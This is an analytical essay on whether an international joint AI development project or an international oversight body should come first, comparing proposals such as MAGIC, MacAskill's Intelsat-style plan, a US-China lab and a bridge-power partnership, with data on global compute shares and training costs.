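# Joint AI development or international oversight first: the dispute over order

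## The two institutions and what it means for one to come first

Most proposals for governing advanced AI internationally involve one or both of two institutions. A joint project, also called a consortium or, loosely, a "CERN for AI", is an organisation that several governments fund and govern together to build advanced AI. An oversight body, nicknamed an "IAEA for AI", is an international organisation that sets standards for AI developers and checks that they comply, but does not build AI itself. Many people want both but disagree about which should come first.

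The nicknames come from two organisations founded in the 1950s. CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which European governments founded in 1954 to pay for machines that none of them could afford alone. It has 23 member states, according to Chatham House, a London policy institute. Each state has one vote on the governing council and sends two delegates, one representing its government and the other its scientists. CERN builds and runs instruments but does not carry out inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, publishes nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to reactors and fuel plants to check that states are not diverting civilian material into weapons. *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, Siegele's article for The Economist, gives a roughly accurate summary of the difference, calling CERN "a research outfit" and the IAEA "a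 nuclear cop".

The AI versions of these two institutions would mainly have to govern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training one takes a great deal of compute, meaning specialised chips and processing time on them. Would-be inspectors focus on the chips because compute on this scale is bulky and hard to hide. Distributed training, in which one model trains across data centres in different places, makes inspection harder. Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights, which fits on a few drives. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so anyone running a joint project has to worry about theft.

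### Four models and where the two institutions fit

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs that international institutions might do. Four concern technology and its spread: safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper groups all eight into four model institutions.

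The lightest proposed institution is a Commission on Frontier AI, which would assemble experts to report on AI's benefits and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Ho and colleagues were not sure it could work, because the climate panel's latest assessment drew on 14,000 papers and there was no comparable literature on the risks of advanced AI in 2023.

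An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help regulators apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from countries reporting on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, to an international organisation auditing national regulators, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety, to inspectors finding and entering large data centres. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get states to agree. Enforcement need not involve inspectors. States already close their airspace to flights from countries without the aviation body's certification, and Ho and colleagues suggest that they could refuse AI imports on the same principle.

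A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire cutting-edge AI and distribute it. In its modest form, it would resemble Gavi, the public-private partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries, and might simply contract with existing AI companies. In its ambitious form, it would give a neutral coalition powerful AI, so falling behind in a race between states would matter less.

The fourth model, an AI Safety Project, would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models to work on reducing the risks. But companies may not grant enough access, and the project may draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that have the frontier models.

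The oversight body is the Governance Organization, if it has real monitoring powers. The joint project is the Collaborative, if it trains its own models rather than just buying them. There was confusion early on over what "CERN for AI" means, since Ho and colleagues name CERN as a precedent for the Safety Project and not for the Collaborative. For a body that holds a dangerous technology, they cite two nuclear precedents, the reactor fuel bank that the IAEA runs and the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed after the Second World War.

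They also rate each job against each aim. For managing geopolitical risk, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs both get a "yes", and developing frontier AI together gets a "maybe". For safe development and use, setting standards gets a "yes", while joint development and monitoring both get a "maybe". These are eleven people's judgements from 2023, not measurements, but overall they express more confidence in oversight than in joint development.

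The argument about order starts from how each body could depend on the other. Ho and colleagues suggest offering access to the Collaborative's technology as a reward for states that accept strict rules. If states join for that reward, something like the joint project has to exist before the rules can bind many of them. But Ho and colleagues also warn that a coalition may be unable to share cutting-edge AI widely without causing proliferation, the spread of dangerous capability to more states, companies or groups. If they are right, the rules should be in place before the project develops technology worth stealing.

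### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, reportedly counted 14 proposals and three existing projects that use the name. The organisers of a public debate at GCSP, a security policy centre also in Geneva, asked whether the goal was a central facility, a distributed network or a shared fund. The name has four recurring meanings, and the most important difference between them here is how many organisations end up building frontier models.

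The most radical proposal is a merger. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who co-wrote the 2023 typology, proposes pooling the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian effort, which would in time become the leading developer of advanced AI. On this argument, one clear leader could slow down for safety without a small, reckless project catching up by cutting corners. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, describes a similar megaproject that would centralise frontier training runs in one facility. Some versions add an exclusive mandate, under which only the joint project may train models above some level of capability or compute. Brundage acknowledges that the word "CERN" leaves much open, including which countries join, whether private development continues alongside, and "the order of operations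 among different steps".

A second group wants a new public laboratory. CLAIRE, a European research network, traces its work on the idea to 2018 on its *CERN for AI* page and calls for publicly owned AI infrastructure, with research and early-stage development attached. Pataki, Reddel and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels want the European Union to build its own "world-class, trustworthy AI models". Such a laboratory would add another developer without merging any of the existing ones.

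Others mean a safety research centre. Chatham House reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, have both argued for an international institution to do safety research, and it describes a version that would build no AI systems of its own. The centre would produce tests, auditing tools and datasets that companies have little reason to pay for. Chatham House also warns that such a centre would probably not control the most capable models, so it would depend on companies to let it study theirs. This is the same kind of institution as Ho and colleagues' Safety Project. It is not a joint project in the sense defined above, and most arguments about order do not concern it.

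There is also a European industrial programme. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a partnership of researchers and companies to develop advanced AI and called it "akin to" CERN, according to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* places her call, as a remedy for scattered investment, alongside Mario Draghi's report on Europe's weakness in technology. The Centre for Future Generations' *the RAISE trilemma*, a press release about the EU's flagship AI initiative, has since warned that without focus the initiative could become "everything and nothing at once". CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a similar complaint from the computer scientists Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who want one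 research centre and not just computing investments scattered across the continent.

Hoos also signed a plan with wider membership, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", its term for countries that have real AI talent and compute but cannot sustain frontier development alone. This is also a joint project, but it is meant to compete with American and Chinese developers and would have no power to replace them.

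An argument for one of these designs can fail for another. For example, the claim that one developer is easier to control than ten supports merging the ten, but not founding an eleventh laboratory.

### Three senses of "first"

The project-first view holds that states should found the joint project before international oversight, or as the route to it. Designs for the project range from MAGIC, a proposed multinational consortium with an exclusive mandate, to a venture modeled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium. The oversight-first view holds that binding standards and verification must exist before any joint project. Verification means the procedures and tools one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement. One oversight-first plan starts with red lines, which are AI capabilities or uses that an agreement forbids outright, and then sets up an agency to police them.

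"First" can mean earlier in time. This is the weakest sense, because institutions take years to build and their construction can overlap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national regulation, an oversight body, a non-proliferation treaty and a US-led joint project with allies, and predicts that progress on them will be "incremental and evolutionary" over years or decades. Someone who wants all four may not care much which is in place first.

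In a stronger sense, one step comes first when it is a legal condition for the next. Under the Future of Life Institute's pairing of the two institutions, only countries that sign a verifiable commitment to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of compute, and the joint project could share its models only under the oversight body's supervision. Oversight would come first in this sense even if the two bodies opened on the same day.

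"First" can also mean having first claim on political effort, since diplomats, ministers and legislators can push only so many things at once. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier takes the order of topics in a 2024 US Senate roadmap on AI as a sign of what the senators cared about most, and objects that they favoured regulation to support innovation over investment in research on AI risk. That dispute is about which should get more attention, and nobody in it proposes that one wait until the other is finished.

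Brundage and the bridge-power Blueprint both want governments to put effort into a joint project now, so both are project-first in political effort. Neither plan opens with an inspectorate. They disagree about conditions. The Blueprint, by Abecassis and colleagues, lists pooled computing power as the partnership's first advantage and urges bridge powers to act before their dependence on others deepens. Brundage calls it "a bad idea to jump straight into pooling insights on AI capabilities", or compute, because thieves would probably take whatever the project learned. In Brundage's sequence, the project first raises the protection of its weights to the top of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, then works out how to reach the highest grade of safety, and only then advances capabilities. Brundage allows for overlap and early pilots, but the order is still fairly strict.

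On that point, Brundage is closer to the people who want red lines than to the other advocates of a joint project. A large difference remains, though, because Brundage's conditions are promises that a project makes to itself, and an oversight-first critic would want someone outside the project to enforce them.

### Who holds the compute

The order matters more because only a few countries can build frontier models. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of global AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Their chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents (a unit based on the performance of one widely used Nvidia chip) for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 combined. The American and Chinese percentages are a little older than the chart's date suggests, since they match the research group Epoch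 AI's May 2025 figures for the performance of large chip clusters.

Newer estimates, which count differently, give a similar picture. An October 2026 update on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, drawing on customs records, finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for everyone else. The gap seems to be widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same work, puts the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026. The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a scenario project on the continent's AI future, assumes a European share of about 5% in 2026, down from the 6–7% that analysts estimated for early 2025.

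The figure for China is the least certain. Europe 2031 gives China 11.5% of the world total by electrical power but only about 5% by chip performance, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median implies a total for China of about two million, almost nine times the number in the Blueprint's chart. The chart's number is probably lower because it covers only clusters that Epoch had identified. Uncertainty this large would make it harder to verify an agreement by counting chips.

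Most of the chips in "the American share" belong to companies, not the American government. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A president could sign a founding treaty for a joint project and still have to buy, commandeer or bargain for most of the compute the country was supposed to contribute.

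Either institution could exist without the United States, but a joint project would then start with a small fraction of the world's compute, and an oversight body would have no inspectors where most of the chips are. Much therefore depends on what a state or company can expect if it refuses to join, known as its outside option. Washington and five companies can currently refuse and carry on with most of the world's AI compute.

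## The case for founding one joint project first

The first argument for starting with a joint project is that competition discourages developers from making AI safer. Brundage points out that many companies have models of similar capability and keep secrets to protect their lead, so none has much room to stop and make a model safer. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, call what a careful developer gives up a "safety tax". Connecting a model to the internet and training it with more compute make it more capable and easier to sell, so in a competitive market the less safe system tends to win. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, see the same pressure on governments. If the United States and China race, each has reason to spend less on controlling its systems because it fears that caution will put it behind.

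An AI developer with no rivals could pause its work without being overtaken. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill counts this among the main gains from an international project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill thinks even pauses of a few months could be very valuable if they came at the right time. He expects far more work on safety once AI systems can do the research themselves, so he thinks the best time to slow down is after such systems exist and before much stronger ones do.

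Consolidation should also leave less to guard, since ten developers have ten sets of weights, ten staffs and ten networks that a thief could target. Brundage adds that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one project today, and possibly not the most advanced one. A single project would also be easier to supervise. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint in development. If there were only one frontier developer, that team would see all frontier development without needing access to ten companies.

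A joint project is less certain to improve security than to improve supervision. One project would have fewer systems to protect but not necessarily fewer components, according to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, and it might provoke larger and earlier attacks. Governments could also help several companies improve their security without merging them.

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that audits of finished models come too late, because a system could gain dangerous abilities during training. They want constant supervision and the power to abort a training run. Inspectors could do that in principle, but they would have to be present at every developer all the time. Putting frontier training in one joint project makes the supervision practical, which gives states a reason to build the project as a way to achieve oversight, and not just send inspectors.

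The case for founding a joint project first depends on the project having no serious rival, and founding it does not ensure that. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that a "CERN for AGI" would not by itself remove competing companies or stop powerful countries from running their own projects. He doubts that any version now feasible would be big enough to take a commanding lead. Without further measures to deal with rivals, the joint project would be one more competitor. The designs below differ mostly in which measures they add.

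### MAGIC: one facility and a ban on the rest

Hausenloy and colleagues would give MAGIC the exclusive right to train models with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Member states would order cloud providers to block anyone else's training runs above that limit, which the providers could do because they already track the size of runs for their own business. Members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export chips, chip designs or manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Members would have to verify one another's enforcement, so a joint project might still need its own verification system.

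Inside the facility, researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to redesign them so that people could understand them and predict their limits. They would build more capable models only after proving the current generation safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, because members could share the discoveries at almost no cost.

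MAGIC would be secured like a weapons laboratory. It would keep its sensitive systems off the internet, limit what each group of staff can see, monitor their lifestyles and forbid them to do similar work elsewhere after leaving. Anyone who leaked information could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. Many countries would join the ban but only a few would take part in the research, so most would give up developing frontier AI in return for a share of the benefits and would never see the laboratory's most sensitive work.

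Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. A single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many groups with different ideas, so they offer a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a less secure fallback. Safety research could also backfire if MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model and the method leaked, because outsiders could then apply it to their largest models. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, so MAGIC would have to keep lowering the threshold.

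That last remedy would be hard on ordinary companies. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, describes 10²⁴ FLOP as about the size of ChatGPT, in a text addressed to the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. A cap at that level would now restrict many commercial models that nobody considers frontier, and each reduction would restrict more.

Miotti softens the scheme with a second, lower threshold. Companies could train models freely below the lower threshold, but between the two they would have to give a regulator positive evidence that the risks were acceptably low. MAGIC would set both thresholds and certify the regulators. It would also maintain an emergency system for halting training runs and withdrawing models already in use. Governments would test this system with regular drills, and Miotti suggests one in which a government and OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

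MAGIC would therefore be both a joint project and an oversight body. An exclusive mandate makes it convenient to combine these roles, but it also lets MAGIC set and lower a threshold that applies to every organisation except itself.

The joint project also comes later in these plans than the name "project-first" suggests. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and a few other countries imposing national moratoria, then turning these into a treaty, and then creating MAGIC. In Miotti's similar timetable, one major country caps compute, builds its own emergency system and drafts a treaty. It presents the treaty six months after the UK summit, and most of the leading AI powers sign within a year of the summit. Those dates have passed without any such treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside political feasibility, which is reasonable for a paper that describes an end goal.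 But the strictest version of the project-first view begins with a prohibition, so the hardest part of the politics comes before there is any project to offer.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill starts from what the United States might accept and models the joint project on Intelsat, whose members held shares in its satellite network and voted according to their investment. Other democracies would first form a coalition to bargain together, then make a deal with the United States. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. China, the EU and others could buy in later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

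Members could train models above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the models were not learning to automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's and is more a licensing rule than a ban. Countries outside the project that kept to the limit would count as "in good standing" and get cheap access to models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would shut everyone else out of AI-related trade.

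The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, rather than build a large engineering staff of its own. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise manage. Under MacAskill's proposal, companies that do not want to merge can become well-paid contractors and buy shares. The project would be extremely expensive, since MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The spending would also bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in exchange for more control over the final stretch of development. That trade is a bad one if the project speeds up development and then cannot slow it down.

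#### How the votes work

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. Non-founding members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies and individuals could also buy shares, but only countries would vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States, with 52%, would make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to build into the AI, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade five other founders, and any four founders could block a major decision. The United States could also block any decision, because the other members don't have enough votes for a majority without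 it.

If countries held all the equity, the vote threshold would be harder to meet than the founder threshold. All nine founders together have 67%, just over two thirds. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares of just under 1.9% each, the United States and five of them would have about 61%, and would need another five or six points from the remaining founders or from countries that joined later.

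If companies hold some of the equity as non-voting shares, fewer votes exist and the American percentage of the votes rises. The table counts only voting equity.

| Who holds the equity | Points of equity that vote | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of it | 100 | 52.0% |
| Companies hold half of the 23 points for sale | 88.5 | 58.8% |
| Companies hold all 23 points | 77 | 67.5% |
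| Companies hold all 23, and the 10 reserved points carry no votes | 67 | 77.6% |

The United States alone would hold two thirds of the vote if 22 points of equity carried no vote, and it would probably start in that position. The project would sell the 23 points in stages, and unsold shares presumably do not vote, so the United States would have 67.5% of the vote on the first day and would drop below two thirds only as other countries bought in.

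The requirement for six founders' support would still restrain the United States, but it appears in MacAskill's summary of the plan and not in the attached draft treaty, which requires only two thirds of the votes. Amending the treaty also counts as a major decision. Read literally, the draft would let the United States rewrite the treaty alone on the day the project opened. This is surely a slip in a document that MacAskill describes as work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its specifics, and one added clause would fix it. But much of the protection for the other eight founders depends on that clause.

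#### Power and speed

The most serious objection to any single project is that it concentrates power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario of very fast progress in which the first project to build AGI decides what happens to the world next, and gives power back to others only if it chooses to. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* says the overall balance is very unclear, but tentatively suggests that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power.

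MacAskill replies that a coalition is safer than a single country. He argues that each member will insist on checks because it fears being overpowered by the others, and that a group of democratic leaders is unlikely to agree on a dictatorship because few of them want to be dictators. This seems right but incomplete, because the coalition restrains its strongest member, the United States, only if at least four smaller members are willing to defy it, probably while they depend on it for the most important technology in the world.

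MacAskill therefore adds physical checks. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to shut-off switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part. If the split were secure, nobody could use the weights unless six founders agreed. These measures guard against the United States taking over the data centres after AGI arrives. MacAskill admits that Washington might refuse the switches, and suggests a weaker version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Bostrom describes another variant, in which data centres keep running only while enough countries send them signed messages, so that no one small country could stop everything.

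Multinational bodies are also slow. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) answers that other countries need influence over only a small number of decisions, while the United States runs the project from day to day. This would work, but it weakens the reply about power, because Washington would make every fast-tracked decision alone. For example, a two-thirds vote would set the policy on when to scale up, but a decision to pause at an unforeseen moment is not on the list of major decisions. The United States would make that decision unless another founder used the off switch.

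A coalition of nine democracies also leaves China outside, at least at first, which undermines the claim that the project would have no rival to race. The Forethought paper on a single Western project warns that China might respond by speeding up, trying harder to steal the weights or blockading Taiwan. American leaders who had centralised AI development to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even with a bigger lead. MacAskill lists the risk of racing or conflict with China as a drawback of the plan. He proposes offering China shares and benefits, but has no assurance that it would accept them.

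MacAskill still tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option. He has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve the problem of controlling AI. If he is right, the first step of the argument for consolidation is weaker than it looks.

### A laboratory for the United States and China

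Goldstein and Salib propose merging the rival American and Chinese AI projects. They worry more about war than about careless development. A country that is losing a race for military supremacy has a reason to attack before its rival wins, so the race is dangerous even while it is still undecided.

Supporters of a joint project reject disarmament because a government that gives up frontier AI also gives up medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth, whereas one that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals. This is a good argument against a general halt, but a much weaker one against red lines, which would leave most of the civilian benefits intact.

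Their alternative relies on models costing almost nothing to copy. If the leader shares its best model, the follower catches up at once and there is nothing left to race for. But neither government would believe the other's promise to share, since each could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib propose to solve this by making a shared laboratory the best in the world. They imagine OpenAI and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, combining as "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investments into it, and it would recruit the best researchers from both countries and acquire the most compute in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also divide the compute for running the models about equally, because a country that can run only a few copies of a model gets little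 use from it.

This is the project-first position in its purest form, with no prior ban and no inspectorate. But the two countries would still have a problem of trust, because the laboratory removes the race only if neither has a better system at home, and the laboratory's own staff would be well placed to build one. Goldstein and Salib count leaks between the two sides as an advantage, since both are supposed to advance together. The same leaks would help a secret national project, which could use everything the laboratory learned and add a few ideas of its own. The only safeguard is the laboratory's lead in talent and compute, and governments would need some way to check that nobody was diverting either.

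The equal split would also require a large concession from the United States. If the two countries pooled all their AI compute and divided it equally, the United States would give up more than two fifths of its chips, based on Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share.

### Merging companies by degrees

Companies may refuse to merge, and competition law may forbid it. Brundage takes both problems seriously and suggests growing the project in small steps, so that no company has to risk much at once. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%. Companies could also sign contracts that bind them only after enough others have signed.

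Brundage thinks that companies might join a joint project to avoid heavy regulation or nationalisation, which governments may impose if they come to see the industry as reckless. Chip makers and builders of data centres would find new customers. Governments would have to give special permission for some of the cooperation, because American antitrust law has no exception for safety.

The gradual approach doesn't require a global ban at the start, and it may be the most realistic way for companies to begin. But while each company contributes 1% of its compute, it can keep racing with the other 99%. The early stages could produce better security and shared safety research, though competitors could work together on those without merging. The project gains the freedom to slow down only near the end, when it is far ahead of everyone else. Even then, as Brundage says, the strength of those outside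 the project limits how long it can wait.

Brundage also tries to separate where AI is developed from who controls it. One project could do the frontier development while many governments and the public help decide how the AI behaves and how much risk to accept. People chosen at random might make some of the decisions. This would guard against a country with a secret AI programme sabotaging the joint project by voting to delay it while its own programme catches up. Random selection would not make the organisation quick, and Brundage concedes that the organisation could become a huge and ineffective bureaucracy. He wants a plan for winding it down to be in place before anyone sets it up.

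### Whether rules need joint research first

Another argument for founding a joint project first is that governments do not yet know what rules to write. Frazier makes the general case with car safety. American insurers and state governments collect accident data, engineers use it to design crash tests, and regulators use the results to tighten standards, which leads to harder tests. Frazier calls this a research-regulation cycle and thinks it should start with research. The cycle for cars started decades late, and early rules responded to accident reports that often omitted the cause of the crash.

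Frazier wants AI research to be international because it needs more data, compute and expertise than most governments can assemble, and because national programmes tend to shift their focus to competitiveness. For example, the task force behind a proposed American research resource asked for $2.6 billion and said the resource was partly meant to keep the country dominant in AI.

Miotti's paper offers some unintended support for starting with a joint project. It proposes requiring companies to prove that a potentially dangerous model is safe before they train it, but acknowledges that experts do not know how to do this. An inspectorate founded now could count chips and read documents, but it would have no accepted test for whether a frontier model was safe, which a joint project might produce. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* goes further, proposing that the project develop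 the technology for verifying future agreements to limit AI.

Using Frazier's argument this way presents two difficulties. First, some rules require much less knowledge than others. A safety standard requires an understanding of what makes a model safe, but a cap on compute requires only a number and a way to enforce it. Second, ignorance may even be a reason to adopt the cap, since it gives researchers more time.

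The other difficulty is that Frazier means research into risks, not joint development, and is sceptical of a CERN for AI. Several of CERN's members closed their own physics laboratories and sent the money and staff to Geneva. Frazier doubts that countries would do the same with AI while they treat it as a source of military and economic power. He considers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change more feasible, because it would summarise research done elsewhere and cost much less. It would have to report far more often than the panel does, which is every six or seven years. His argument therefore supports putting knowledge before rules, but it does not show that states must build frontier models together to get that knowledge.

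### Bostrom's faster alternative

Bostrom thinks AGI may arrive before anyone can negotiate a treaty. His alternative, open global investment, would leave development with companies and let foreign governments, pension funds and individuals buy shares in them, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. A company could reserve shares with extra votes for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI. The host government would regulate the company as it does now, but would promise not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell.

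Bostrom argues that investors and courts already understand property rights, whereas nobody has tested a new kind of international organisation under this much strain. Private investors could fund the work. Rivals with shares in the leading company would risk losing money if they sabotaged it, and rich and influential Americans with shares would resist a government takeover. A version of this shared-ownership model could start immediately, because foreigners can already buy shares in many of the companies involved.

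Much of this is persuasive against a purely American state project, Bostrom's main target. He calculates, for example, that ownership of a nationalised American project would be more unequal across the world than share ownership is now. That comparison has little bearing on a project that many governments own.

Bostrom describes two versions of the model without favoring either, which weakens the argument from speed against a joint project. In the first, several companies compete much as they do today. Governments could adopt this version at once, but it would leave in place the race that, according to the case for consolidation, makes developers careless. In the second, a single company leads and can buy up its competitors, while the government waives antitrust enforcement, obstructs the remaining rivals and presses other countries to ban theirs. This version could provide the freedom to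 slow down, but it needs most of the same mergers and prohibitions that make a joint project hard.

Bostrom reasonably replies that if circumstances changed so much that America and China were willing to close their own projects and join a shared one, they might also be willing to let a single company lead, with everyone free to invest. He concedes that China might find it easier to give way to an organisation of governments than to an American corporation. MacAskill does not expect politicians to adopt his plan in ordinary times. He wants a detailed design ready in case some event suddenly changes their minds. A draft treaty would then save some of the time that Bostrom worries about.

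Bostrom presents open investment as a substitute for a jointly owned project, but as compatible with international bodies that set standards, monitor companies or enforce rules. He expects that such bodies could develop gradually around the companies. If governments have only a few years, they may get further by supervising existing developers than by trying to replace them.

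## The case for a partnership of countries behind the frontier

Most countries can neither merge the leading AI developers nor supervise them, because the developers are American or Chinese. A second kind of project-first proposal would have these countries build frontier models together, without an exclusive mandate. Members would get AI that no foreign government could switch off, and more influence when governments later negotiate international rules.

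The most detailed version of this case is the bridge-power Blueprint, a memo that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025 with researchers from many other institutions.

### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country without frontier models of its own has two bad options. It can adopt American or Chinese systems and become dependent on them. The supplier's government could then restrict the service, keep the best versions at home or copy sensitive data, and the developer would decide the models' values. Or the country can limit its use of foreign AI and fall behind other countries in productivity, science and military power. Dependency is worst in public services such as tax collection, because citizens cannot opt out of them the way a company can change its supplier.

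They compare four ways for a bridge power to get frontier AI:

| Strategy | Distance from the frontier | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed foreign models | Several months behind | Weak, since the supplier can deny service | Low at first |
| Adopt open models, whose weights anyone can download | More than six months behind | Partial | Low |
| Back national champions | Behind, because each country works alone | Partial, and may need foreign owners | High for each country |
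| Form a multinational partnership | Competitive, if members pool resources and choose their bets well | Strong | Shared |

Abecassis and colleagues adapted this comparison from an earlier proposal, *An Airbus for AI*, and added the partnership themselves. The first three rows describe what countries already do. The fourth is a forecast about an organisation that does not exist, so it unsurprisingly comes out best.

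Open models are the partnership's most serious rival. The Blueprint concedes that they may be good enough for many commercial uses, and that some trail the best closed models by only about three months in certain capabilities. Nobody can take back weights that a country has already downloaded, but access to the next generation is less certain. Licences can forbid important uses, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military ones, and security agencies may stop developers from releasing weights once the models are dangerous enough. These risks are a good reason not to rely on open models forever. But as long as developers keep releasing them, a joint model a year behind the frontier would be worse than one that countries could download for free.

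### What the members would pool

The economic argument for a partnership is that its members can split the cost of training a model. That cost is the same for one country as for twenty, while the cost of running the model grows with the number of people using it.

Abecassis and colleagues count on public machines for compute, such as Germany's Jupiter, with 24,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), and five planned European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Distributed training could link some of these sites, though it might also help dangerous capabilities spread. Members would share the cost of expert data labelling, which American companies pay for privately. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, so that enough good researchers work in the same place. Countries could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive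 licences in proportion.

The evidence on talent is weaker than it looks. According to the Blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The count uses Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning" and includes people from those countries who now work in California. It therefore measures how many researchers bridge powers could try to recruit, not how many would accept. Citations are also a rough guide to who can manage a very large training run.

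The Blueprint cites Meta as a company that had plenty of compute and data but seems to have struggled for lack of leading researchers. This example supports the claim that talent matters, but it is also discouraging for Europe, since Meta could offer those researchers far more chips than any European project could.

### What catching up would cost

Abecassis and colleagues start from an estimate that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $480 million to train in 2025, including hardware and electricity but not staff. To project later training costs, they multiply this figure by 2.4 each year, the growth rate from 2016 to 2024. For the cost of the largest chip cluster, they start at $3 billion and multiply by 1.9 each year.

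| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These prices cover one training run and one cluster. A leading developer may pay for several of each in a year, along with experiments and failed runs. The figures also leave out the chips members would need to run the finished model for their citizens and companies.

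The projections are probably too low. Developers rarely publish the cost of a run, so the figure for 2026 is hard to check directly, but the Blueprint's notes include some much higher forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, four to nine times the projection. Announced spending on Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, was more than $100 billion a year, far above the $20.6 billion projected for a leading cluster in 2028. If costs kept growing at the projected rate, a run would cost about $38 billion in 2030, whereas MacAskill's plan for an American-led project allows for a run of $1 trillion by then.

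The growth rate of spending matters more than the starting point. If the leaders' spending on a training run multiplies by 2.4 each year, a laboratory with a tenth of their budget spends what they spent about 2.6 years earlier. Its models would not be quite that far behind, because chips get cheaper and the leaders' methods become known. But if its budget stayed fixed, its spending would fall another year behind every year.

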